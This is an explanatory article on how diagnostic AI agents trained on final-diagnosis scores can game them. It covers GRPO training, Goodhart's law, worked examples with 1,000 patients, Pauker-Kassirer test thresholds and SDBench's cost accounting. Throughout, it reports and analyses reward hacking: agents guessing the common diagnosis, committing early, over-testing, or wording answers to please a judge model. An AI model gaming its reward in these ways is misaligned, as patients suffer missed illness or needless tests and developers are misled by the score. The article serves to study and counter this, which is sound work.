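# How diagnostic AI agents game a score based only on the final diagnosis, and whether grading the work-up fixes it

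## How a diagnostic agent works and how it is scored

A diagnostic agent is an AI system that chooses questions and tests one step at a time and then gives a final diagnosis. Most current agents are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and exchange messages with a program that simulates a patient. Earlier medical language models mostly answered exam questions. They received a complete written case, including symptoms, laboratory values and scans, and returned one answer. An agent starts with little more than a complaint and has to find out the rest through questions and tests, each of which takes time or money and may carry some risk.

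A work-up is the sequence of questions, examinations and tests that precedes a diagnosis. A score based only on the final diagnosis gives a correct answer the same mark whether it followed a careful work-up or almost none. This matters because developers use such scores to train agents as well as to rank them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) describe rewarding only the final outcome as the dominant way to train language agents that gather information and then act. They consider it an open question whether this teaches a sound procedure or a shortcut.

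### One case through the loop

In an invented example, a patient has pain in the lower right abdomen. The agent sees the complaint and a short history. It could ask a question (has the pain moved?), order a test, or name a disease at once. It orders a blood count, which shows a high white cell count. That fits appendicitis but also many other conditions, so the agent orders a CT scan of the abdomen. The report describes a swollen appendix with a thickened wall. The agent gives acute appendicitis as its final diagnosis, the episode ends, and a scoring program compares the answer with the diagnosis on file.

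*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this loop for an agent called DiagAgent. At step t, the agent's state is s_t = (I, E_t), where I is the initial description of the patient and E_t is the list of tests so far with their results. The agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose a move from its state, picks either another test or the final diagnosis. If it picks a test, the test and its result are added to E_t and the agent chooses again. The diagnosis ends the loop, so the agent has to learn when to stop testing.

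A turn limit keeps episodes from running on indefinitely. DiagAgent has 12 turns. The instructions in *MedAction* (2026), another training project, allow eight and require the agent to give its current best diagnosis at each turn and choose whether to continue or commit. If the turns run out, the latest diagnosis counts as the answer. The prompt also includes advice that a focused work-up usually takes two to four tests, so some of such an agent's apparent restraint in ordering tests may come from its prompt rather than its training.

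Letting a half-trained agent order scans for real people would be unacceptable, so training uses a simulated patient, a program that answers the agent's questions and returns test results. Murphy and Saenz use a very simple one. For each case, the software draws a hidden level of severity and a fixed set of yes-or-no findings, then reveals a finding when the agent asks for it. Qiu and colleagues trained a language model on hospital records to write a plausible result for any test, given the patient's earlier results and profile. The profile includes the true diagnosis, which the agent never sees. *ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several programs. One plays the patient and has access only to what a patient could report. Another holds the full record, and a laboratory program looks up results there or predicts them if the hospital never ran the test.

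Checking the final diagnosis by exact text match would fail because the same disease can be described in different words, such as "acute appendicitis" and "inflammation of the appendix". Many projects therefore use a judge, a language model that decides whether a diagnosis is correct or whether the work-up meets a written criterion. Qiu and colleagues use Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, to decide whether two diagnoses mean the same thing. Instead of using a language model for this step, Chen and colleagues require their agent to answer with a code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and compare the codes using fixed rules.

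### Outcome reward and process reward

An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final diagnosis is judged correct. The simplest version is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. A process reward depends on the steps of the work-up, whether or not the final diagnosis is correct. For example, the agent might get credit for a test that a doctor also ordered, or for an item on a list that physicians wrote for the case.

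DiagAgent's reward scores both the diagnosis and the work-up. A correct diagnosis earns 1, and finishing within 12 turns earns 0.1. The work-up part compares the agent's tests with a reference set drawn from the patient's hospital record. It uses the F1 score, which is twice the number of tests the two lists share, divided by the total length of both lists. This part has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the reference set for the appendicitis case holds the blood count and the CT scan, and the agent orders both plus an unnecessary thyroid test, then gives the correct diagnosis within 12 turns. The F1 score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8, and the total reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.5. With the same tests and a wrong diagnosis, the agent would still earn 0.5.

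Murphy and Saenz use the term "outcome-only" a little more loosely. Their agents end by choosing a clinical action, such as emergency treatment, and the reward is

R = U − c × n,

where U is the value of that action given the patient's true condition, n is the number of questions, and c is a fee of 0.03 per question. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. This goes beyond a pure outcome reward, since it counts the questions, but it takes no account of which questions they were. An agent pays the same fee for the finding that settles the case and for one that has no bearing on it.

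Training and evaluation both average the reward over many cases, so the average depends on each disease's base rate, which is how common it is among the patients or cases the agent sees. In the main test set for Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic task, 2 of 60 cases are high-risk. An agent that got both wrong would lose only about three percentage points on a plain accuracy score.

### How training turns a score into behaviour

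In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a case, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Nobody has to supply the right sequence of tests. Developers often train the model to imitate examples first, so that it at least produces well-formed requests. Qiu and colleagues used 1,000 selected cases for this step before starting reinforcement learning.

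Most of the studies of diagnostic agents use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model makes several attempts at the same case. The software scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score of this attempt − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, the number Murphy and Saenz use, at the abdominal pain case, and two end in the correct diagnosis. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six were correct, the advantages would be about +0.58 and −1.73. If all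 eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

GRPO compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links this to the large number of attempts that GRPO usually needs per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, though Qiu and colleagues used five. This comparison also means that training can reinforce good behaviour only if some attempt in the group already shows it. If none of the eight attempts orders the CT scan, the scores can't show that a CT scan would have helped.

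A second limitation is that, under an outcome reward, GRPO gives one advantage to the entire attempt, so every token, or word fragment, that the agent wrote receives the same credit. In a successful attempt at the appendicitis case, the thyroid test and the CT scan both get +1.73. In an attempt where the agent ordered sensible tests and then misread the scan, the sensible tests get −0.58. Some of these errors cancel because the thyroid test also appears in failed attempts, but this takes many attempts.

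A score based only on the final answer is less useful for telling good actions from bad ones as an episode gets longer. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for assigning credit, that language agents often act over 10 to 100 turns or more. If one wrong call at turn three makes the final answer wrong, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. This version did better on mathematics than scoring only the final answer. But adding a process reward does not give each step its own credit if the developers add the points for good tests into one total per attempt, because every move still gets the same credit. *MedDDC-Eval* (2026), a study of medical consultation agents, makes the same point about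 standard GRPO, which assigns credit to the whole attempt even though the conversation has many turns.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The final diagnosis is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal of good diagnostic care. The general worry about proxies, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops tracking its goal once people or systems optimise for the measure.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".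 The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to a paper by Goodhart in the volumes from its July 1975 conference in Sydney. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog, Goodhart describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

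In machine learning, the corresponding failure is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without serving the goal it stands for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) attributes it to omissions and artefacts in what developers measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the proxy (the measured reward) must lower expected performance on the true goal. The looser definition also covers an agent whose score rises while its work-ups stay just as poor. Neither definition requires intent to cheat. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), researchers treat the gap between score and goal as a property of the proxy and find that it widens as optimisation pressure grows.

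A metric that works well for comparing finished systems can therefore be a bad training target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small numerical example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | How often the model gives it before training | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
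| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

An evaluator who checked the score on the untrained model would have found little wrong with it, because the model almost always gives answer A or B, and the better of the two scores higher. If training fully maximizes the score, the model gives only answer C. The average score then rises from 0.55 to 0.64, while average quality drops from about 0.74 to 0.40.

Optimisation pressure varies in strength and does not come only from training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising too hard against an imperfect learned reward eventually lowers performance on a better one. They saw this both in reinforcement learning and when software drew several answers and kept the one with the top score. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that, on a benchmark for reward hacking, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and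 R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This comparison covers one model family on one benchmark, so it is suggestive at most of how much training adds.

Studies of diagnostic agents differ in how far they separate the evaluation score from the training reward. Chen and colleagues use the same scores for both. Murphy and Saenz add extra credit for informative questions in some training runs but evaluate every agent on the reward without it, so an agent cannot score well just by collecting the extra credit. The separation is only partial, though, because the reward without extra credit is also used in training.

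### Where such agents stand in late 2026

Much of the research still takes place in simulation, using cases from hospital records or published reports. These simulations have grown quickly. SDBench, Microsoft's test set for step-by-step diagnosis, has 304 cases, while the ClinVerse environment of October 2026 has 150,000. Some systems, such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO, steer existing models through prompts without changing their parameters, while others train a model for the task.

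*TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained agent that works through rare-disease cases. It can choose from 21 physical examinations, 42 tests and eight specialist departments, and a typical case takes 20 to 30 decisions. The agent reached the correct diagnosis in 37.1% of 2,500 cases, more than any other open-weight model the researchers tested. Because it has only 8 billion parameters and the cases were all rare diseases, this result doesn't indicate what the largest commercial models can do. When the researchers also required the agent to have obtained at least half of the available test findings, its success rate fell to 32.5%, so it had made about one in eight of its correct diagnoses with fewer than half of those findings.

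Chen and colleagues found that gathering evidence remains a major bottleneck for agents in ClinVerse, but that agents which collected more information did not necessarily diagnose better.

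## Why a score on the final diagnosis can reward shortcuts

The case against scoring only the final diagnosis rests on three claims. First, the score omits things that matter to patients: the harm, cost and delay of tests, the severity of a missed disease, and the soundness of the evidence behind an answer. Second, some policies neglect these things and still score well. Third, training tends to find such policies. Each claim needs its own support, because the omissions do no damage if whatever raises the score also improves what it leaves out, and a bad policy with a high score is harmless if training never reaches it.

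### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same complaint, caused by a minor illness in 900 of them and a serious one in 100. An agent that always answers "minor", without asking anything, is right 900 times. A second agent gives every patient a test and follows the result. The test has 90% sensitivity (it is positive in 90% of patients with the serious illness) and 90% specificity (it is negative in 90% of the others), so this agent is right for 810 patients with the minor illness and 90 with the serious one, again 900 in total. Both agents get the same score on the final diagnosis, although the first misses all 100 serious cases and the second misses 10.

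Suppose also that a false alarm (calling a minor illness serious) causes 1 unit of harm and a miss causes 20. Guessing then causes 100 × 20 = 2,000 units of harm, and testing causes 10 × 20 + 90 = 290. The table adds some other policies. Its figures are based on repeated tests giving independent results, and they leave out harm from the tests themselves.

| Policy | Correct | Misses | False alarms | Tests | Harm |
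|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "minor" | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Always "serious" | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Test once and follow the result | 900 | 10 | 90 | 1,000 | 290 |
| Retest positives, "serious" only if both are positive | 972 | 19 | 9 | 1,180 | 389 |
| Retest negatives, "serious" if either is positive | 828 | 1 | 171 | 1,820 | 191 |

Retesting the positives gives the most correct diagnoses but causes more harm than a single test, because it misses nine additional serious cases. Retesting the negatives causes the least harm but scores below blind guessing. An accuracy score can therefore lead the agent to retest the wrong patients, apart from any effect on how many tests it orders. The 820 extra tests on the negatives prevent 99 units of harm, so they are worthwhile only if each test burdens the patient less than about 0.12 of a false alarm would.

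If each test subtracts p correct diagnoses from the agent's score, retesting the positives scores 972 − 1,180p, while guessing scores 900. Testing therefore scores higher only when p is below 72/1,180, or about 0.061. At a penalty of 0.03 per test, the testing agent scores about 937, and at 0.10 it scores only 854. With no penalty, the score favors ordering any test that adds accuracy, however small the gain and however unpleasant the test. The penalty changes how much the agent tests, but a miss still lowers its score no more than a false alarm does.

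Murphy and Saenz make a similar comparison before training. They calculate the "best constant gap", which is the expected value of the best policy that asks questions minus that of the best fixed answer. If the agent in the example can test each patient at most twice, with a penalty of 0.03 per test, the gap is about 0.037 of a correct diagnosis per patient, so an agent that learns to guess loses almost nothing.

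### What the score leaves out

A reward based only on the final diagnosis ignores, by definition, how the agent reached it. Many published rewards include other factors. The one Murphy and Saenz use also reflects severity and the number of questions, but not whether the findings justified the action.

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models wait for sufficient evidence before giving a diagnosis. In each of its 1,050 cases, the model receives findings from a published case report one at a time, and after each it either waits or gives a diagnosis, which ends the case. Each case is marked at the turn when the findings first rule out nine plausible alternatives. A correct diagnosis before that turn counts as a timing error, though an accuracy score would give it full marks. Three commercial language models chose the turn, and the researchers kept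 only the cases on which all three agreed. The standard for sufficient evidence is therefore those models' judgement, with a later check by graduate students with medical backgrounds.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested models that could request one item of clinical information per turn. They averaged 66.6% on diagnosis and 43.6% on differential reasoning, which means weighing competing explanations against each other. The two scales may not be equally hard, so we can't infer from the gap how many of the correct diagnoses were lucky. Still, the gap suggests that accuracy is a poor substitute for a direct measure of reasoning.

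Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that scoring everything an agent does gets harder as it gains tools, because quality depends on how the tools combine as well as on how the agent uses each one. The rare-disease agent in *TrustMed-RL* can order 42 tests, which form 861 pairs. Most of those pairs may not matter, but if a fixed fraction does, the number of pairs worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tests, and few evaluation budgets grow that fast.

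### Whether a poor policy can score well

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. The table above contains such a pair. Retesting the positives scores higher on accuracy than testing once (972 to 900) but does more harm (389 to 290).

Their general result covers all policies, including those that choose actions at random with set probabilities. Across all these policies, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist.

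A cleaning robot illustrates the finite case. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is incomplete but safe, since no choice of rooms can raise it while lowering the true value. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two more. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted matters less, combined, than any single thing the reward counts. Leaving test costs out of a diagnostic score may therefore be safe for a blood count in suspected appendicitis, but it would not be for a series of biopsies to name a harmless rash.

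Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is deliberately conservative. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no training run would move from one to the other.

### Whether training finds it

Optimising a flawed reward doesn't always lead to reward hacking. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, it did so in five of nine settings with hand-built flawed rewards. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the true reward often rises and then falls as training optimises the proxy. Stopping early can avoid the fall, but it may also forgo further gains in true reward. Training on diagnostic accuracy could therefore improve an agent's work-ups at first and then make them worse, and the accuracy curve alone wouldn't show when that change happened.

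Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them, and a shared resource limit means that increasing one attribute leaves fewer resources for the others. If optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its minimum. They also give the conditions under which the overall loss can become arbitrarily large: the omitted attributes can fall far enough, and even unlimited gains elsewhere cannot make up for the fall.

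If "few tests" is the unmentioned attribute, minimizing it means ordering as many tests as the turn limit permits. But the proof requires a trade-off at every point, and a diagnostic agent doesn't always face one. Ordering the CT scan in the appendicitis case improves both the answer's accuracy and the evidence for it. Once further tests no longer change any answers, an accuracy score neither rewards nor penalizes ordering more.

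An agent is also more likely to learn a policy that is easy to find by chance, because training can only reinforce what the agent tries. Naming the most common disease takes one step, while a careful work-up takes a series of good choices. In the 1,000-patient example, the first test earns no reward until a second one follows it. In Murphy and Saenz's experiments, training on outcomes often raised the average reward while agents committed to a diagnosis early and failed on rare high-risk cases, even though the reward gave weight to severity.

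### Effort leaves the unmeasured task

Economists had studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they could drill the basic skills on the test. The paper uses a model to work out the conditions under which the critics are right.

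In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker cares about the total amount of work but not how it is divided, and will do a certain amount willingly. A bonus for a measured task discourages attention to the others, since an hour spent on them forfeits the bonus. Their example is a building contractor whose punctuality is measurable but whose care and attention to detail are not. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract of the kind they study has no punctuality bonus, because any bonus would pull all of the contractor's attention towards finishing on time. A fixed wage works better because the contractor will still do some work and is willing to spend part of it on care.

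That remedy does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing from a constant reward. The closest equivalent to work done willingly is whatever sensible habits the model had before training, and the practical equivalent of a smaller bonus is to train the model less hard on the score.

Wang and Huang adapt the model to AI agents. They describe behaviour as if the agent gave each aspect of quality a weight:

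- measured aspect: λ × (its weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (its true importance)
- unmeasured aspect: (1 − λ) × (its true importance)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score drives behaviour. When the effort budget is fixed, for example by a limit on turns or words, the unmeasured aspects always get less effort than they should, and the shortfall grows with λ. This follows from the assumptions, including that each aspect improves only through effort spent on it.

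Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that rewarding a measured task becomes more attractive if work on it makes other tasks easier. For example, the case for paying teachers by test scores would be stronger if teaching basic skills also made higher-order thinking easier to teach. Similarly, whether an accuracy score helps or harms a work-up depends on whether careful evidence-gathering is the easiest route to a correct answer or competes for turns with an easier one.

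### When more information helps

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information, such as the result of a free test, never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected score. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and describes earlier work that anticipated it, by Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a related argument in 1931.

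Let A_j be the possible answers, E_k the possible test results, and EU(A_j | E_k) the expected score of answer A_j after result E_k. Without the test, the reasoner must pick one answer for all results. With it, the reasoner can pick the best answer for each:

max_j Σ_k P(E_k) EU(A_j | E_k) ≤ Σ_k P(E_k) max_j EU(A_j | E_k).

The left side is the largest of several averages, and the right side is the average of the largest values, so the right side is at least as large as the left. The test gives a strict gain unless one answer is best for every result.

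This explains why the first test adds nothing to accuracy in the 1,000-patient example. After a negative result, "minor" is the best answer. After a positive result, 90 of the 180 patients have the serious illness, so "minor" is still as good as "serious". A second positive result leaves 81 serious cases among 90 patients, and switching to "serious" for that group produces the gain of 72. When the score is based on harm, the first test helps on its own. Without it, the best answer is "serious" for everyone, with harm of 900, and the test cuts this to 290.

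Good's result applies when the drawbacks of gathering evidence are negligible. For a patient they often aren't, but an agent whose reward doesn't penalize tests loses nothing by ordering them. An agent that reasons ideally will then over-test, because it orders any test with some chance of improving its answer.

The theorem doesn't always hold, even for ideal reasoners. Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the proof assumes learning something doesn't change the value of the available acts. For someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, a summary of the novel's plot is free information, but reading it spoils the novel. A medical parallel would be an invasive test that leaves the patient too weak for the operation it was supposed to guide. An agent scored only on its diagnosis would lose no points for ordering that test.

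For language models, the more important assumptions are that the reasoner updates its beliefs correctly and then picks the best answer. Feng and colleagues inserted either a repeated finding or irrelevant text into their cases. Neither adds new diagnostic information, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Reordering the same early findings changed 29.0% to 52.9% of outcomes. An ideal reasoner might also stop at a different point if the order changed, so not all of these changes are errors. But outcomes still differed in cases where the model had seen the same findings in both orders and held similar beliefs.

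Strongly misleading evidence lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points compared with weakly misleading evidence. Good's theorem doesn't rule out such losses, because it concerns the average over all possible test results, and the researchers chose these findings to mislead. But the models moved towards a disease that earlier findings had already excluded, which an ideal reasoner would not do. *ROUNDS* (2026) describes a related failure, in which models with enough information to answer correctly drop the right diagnosis when given an unsupported opinion.

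An agent that handles extra findings badly may score higher by not asking for them. Training could therefore push it towards early answers, so a score that doesn't penalize testing won't necessarily lead to over-testing.

### Which kind of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and they call for different repairs. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four.

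| Variant | How the measure and the goal separate | Example in a diagnostic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for luck | Training reinforces a correct guess made on thin evidence |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches conditions where the usual relationship breaks down | With free tests, the agent orders far more than the doctors whose accuracy inspired the score |
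| Causal | Someone acts on a feature that went along with the goal without producing it | The agent orders a test that successful doctors order, without the findings that prompted them |
| Adversarial | An agent with different aims responds to the measure | The agent words its answer to suit the judge |

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional form of Goodhart's law as unavoidable, because selecting for high scores on an inexact measure also selects for its error. The effect is often mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, pushing the measure very high brings little further benefit but doesn't make things worse. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher measure goes with a lower goal among the top scores. More cases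 and repeated attempts help average out luck, but not when the same lucky guess is right in nine cases out of ten.

That guess is better described as an extremal failure. Among agents that order tests, higher accuracy may well go with safer care. That relationship no longer holds for an agent that orders none, and a developer who had only seen agents that order tests would have no warning. The three-answer example in the previous section worked the same way, since training moved the model to an answer it had almost never given before.

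Causal failures matter more once developers reward steps of the work-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned reward may give longer answers higher scores, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

Wording an answer to suit the judge fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, in which an agent raises a measure in a way that the authority who set the incentive overlooked. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a real case from 1989, when a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. More varied patients would do little to prevent this kind of failure, because the weakness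 is in how answers are marked.

### Could enough varied cases solve the problem?

A fair objection is that guessing works here because one illness accounts for 90% of the 1,000 patients. With hundreds of diseases and no dominant one, an agent can be consistently right only by finding out what is wrong with each patient. Even with two illnesses, if half the patients have the serious one, guessing is right 500 times and a single test is right 900 times. Testing then scores higher whenever the penalty per test is below 0.40, compared with 0.061 in the original mix.

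Several experiments support the objection. *MedClarify* (2026) hid one category of information at a time, such as symptoms or laboratory results, and found that diagnostic accuracy fell systematically. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate overall (correlation 0.69), but this might be because more capable models are better at both asking and answering. Feng and colleagues' intervention is better evidence. They took cases in which a model had answered too early and held back its answer until the turn marked as having sufficient evidence. Accuracy in those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. However, a working agent would have to judge for itself when the evidence was sufficient, and in this experiment the model received findings without having to choose any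 tests.

On varied cases, an accuracy score rewards gathering evidence, at least until the answer stops changing. This weakens the claim that outcome rewards generally favour guessing, and it matches the favourable case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the measured and unmeasured tasks support each other. The format of the cases also matters, because a score earned by picking from a list of options can overstate how well a model would diagnose without them. In *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini answered every question in one dermatology set correctly when it could choose from a list, but only 84.8% without the list.

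Variety does less to account for severity, because each miss still loses one point. Developers can give misses more weight by including a larger share of serious cases. In the two-illness example, the harm measure counts a miss 20 times as much as a false alarm. Accuracy on a training set with 20 serious cases for every 9 minor ones would rank policies exactly as that measure ranks them in the original population. But developers would have to decide beforehand how bad each error is, and the agent would learn from a population in which about 69% of patients are seriously ill, compared with 10% in the clinic. With hundreds of diseases, developers would need a weight for every way of mistaking one disease for another, and the mix of cases can't supply them all because it sets only one number per disease.

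The objection is weakest for over-testing. A harder and more varied set of cases gives the agent more situations where another test might correct its diagnosis, and if the score doesn't penalize tests, the agent has no reason to order fewer.

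## Ordering too many tests

Over-testing means ordering tests whose expected benefit to the patient is smaller than their cost and risk. Counting tests is a poor way to detect it. A patient with weeks of unexplained fever may need cultures, several scans and a biopsy, because many diseases could explain the fever and some are treatable. For a patient with an ordinary cold, even one chest X-ray may be too many. A normal result doesn't prove that a test was wasteful, since ruling out a dangerous disease can be very valuable. Whether a test was justified depends on what the doctor or agent could reasonably expect when ordering it.

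In patients with chest pain, doctors often measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, twice within a few hours, because a rising level points to a heart attack. But in a simulator that stores one result per test, repeating a test adds no information, because the second request returns the same number. Software can easily spot such duplicates, but it has more trouble recognizing excessive testing in a long list of different tests that each look reasonable.

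A low cost can also be misleading, because a work-up costs less when it leaves out a necessary test. For this reason, *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, which compares the work-ups that models suggest in English and Polish, calculates costs only for plausible diagnoses whose list of further examinations earned a perfect score.

### When a test is worth ordering

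The classic rule comes from Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). They consider a doctor who can leave a patient untreated, treat at once, or run a test and follow its result. If the disease is improbable enough, the doctor should do nothing, because a positive result would probably be false. If it is probable enough, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would not be reassuring enough to withhold treatment. The test is worth ordering only between two probabilities:

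lower threshold = (f × R + T) / (s × B + f × R)

upper threshold = ((1 − f) × R − T) / ((1 − s) × B + (1 − f) × R)

Here s is the test's sensitivity, f its false-positive rate, B the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, R the harm of treating someone who doesn't, and T the harm of the test. At the lower threshold, the expected benefit of catching the disease equals the expected harm from false positives plus the harm of the test.

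The 1,000-patient example from the previous section fits these formulas, with s = 0.9, f = 0.1, B = 20 and R = 1. If the test does a tenth as much harm as a false alarm (T = 0.1), the thresholds are about 1.1% and 27.6%. A new patient has a 10% chance of the serious illness, which is between the thresholds, so the first test is worthwhile. After a negative result the chance is about 1.2%, just above the lower threshold, so a second test is still worthwhile. After a positive result it is 50%, above the upper threshold, so the doctor should treat the patient without further testing.

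An accuracy score favours retesting patients who tested positive, so a test can be excessive even when it makes the agent's answers more accurate on average.

Doctors seldom know these quantities precisely. Because the simple rule considers one test at a time, it can also undervalue a test that helps only in combination with a later one. It still shows that whether a test is worth ordering depends on what the doctor would do differently after seeing the result.

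### False alarms add up

Suppose a healthy person has 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The 5% rate is realistic for many blood tests, because laboratories commonly define the normal range as the middle 95% of results from healthy people. Independence is less realistic. When results tend to rise and fall together, the chance of at least one false positive is lower, but the expected number is still one per person.

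The problem is worse for rare diseases. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test never misses it but has a 5% false-positive rate, testing all 1,000 gives about 51 positive results, of which one is true. The other 50 people may then have scans or biopsies, which carry their own risks. An agent that tests everyone for rare diseases would give many patients false positives, and a score based only on the final diagnosis would reflect the harm only when a false positive changed the agent's answer.

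### How SDBench prices a work-up

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's SDBench, which records the cost of each work-up as well as the accuracy of the diagnosis. The benchmark is built from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects these cases for their difficulty and teaching value. The diagnoses range from common ones, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, to very rare ones.

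The agent begins with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, but it can commit only once. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and simulates the patient and the laboratory. It gives out a finding only when asked for it specifically, so the agent has to name a particular blood test instead of asking for "blood work".

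In early trials, the gatekeeper returned "Not Available" when a test was missing from the published report, so the agent could infer that the test wasn't part of the original doctors' work-up. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, including both real and invented results. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

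This solution probably makes over-testing look safer than it is, because a result invented to fit the case is unlikely to contain the chance abnormalities that real tests produce. An agent that orders 20 unnecessary tests in SDBench runs up a large bill but may face few of the false leads it would meet in a hospital.

A second language model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

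Each unbroken run of questions is billed as one $300 doctor's visit, however many questions it contains. A language model converts each test order into standard American billing codes, and the software looks up their prices in a 2023 list from a large US health system. More than 98% of the orders matched a code, and a language model estimated prices for the rest.

Nori and colleagues added cost as a second metric to discourage unrealistic behaviour such as "the indiscriminate ordering of imaging or biopsies". They use price as a rough proxy for several burdens of testing, including invasiveness and delay. SDBench reports accuracy and cost separately, so it doesn't set a monetary value on an extra correct diagnosis.

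### The same accuracy for a third of the cost

In the main comparison, Microsoft's MAI-DxO steered OpenAI's o3, which the researchers also tested by itself with a short prompt.

| Agent | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
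| MAI-DxO ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The budgeted MAI-DxO and o3 are almost equally accurate, at 79.9% and 78.6%, but o3 spent more than three times as much per case. Both use the same underlying model, so its medical knowledge can't explain the difference in spending. About $5,450 of o3's average bill was avoidable without any loss of accuracy, though these averages don't show which tests were unnecessary for which patient.

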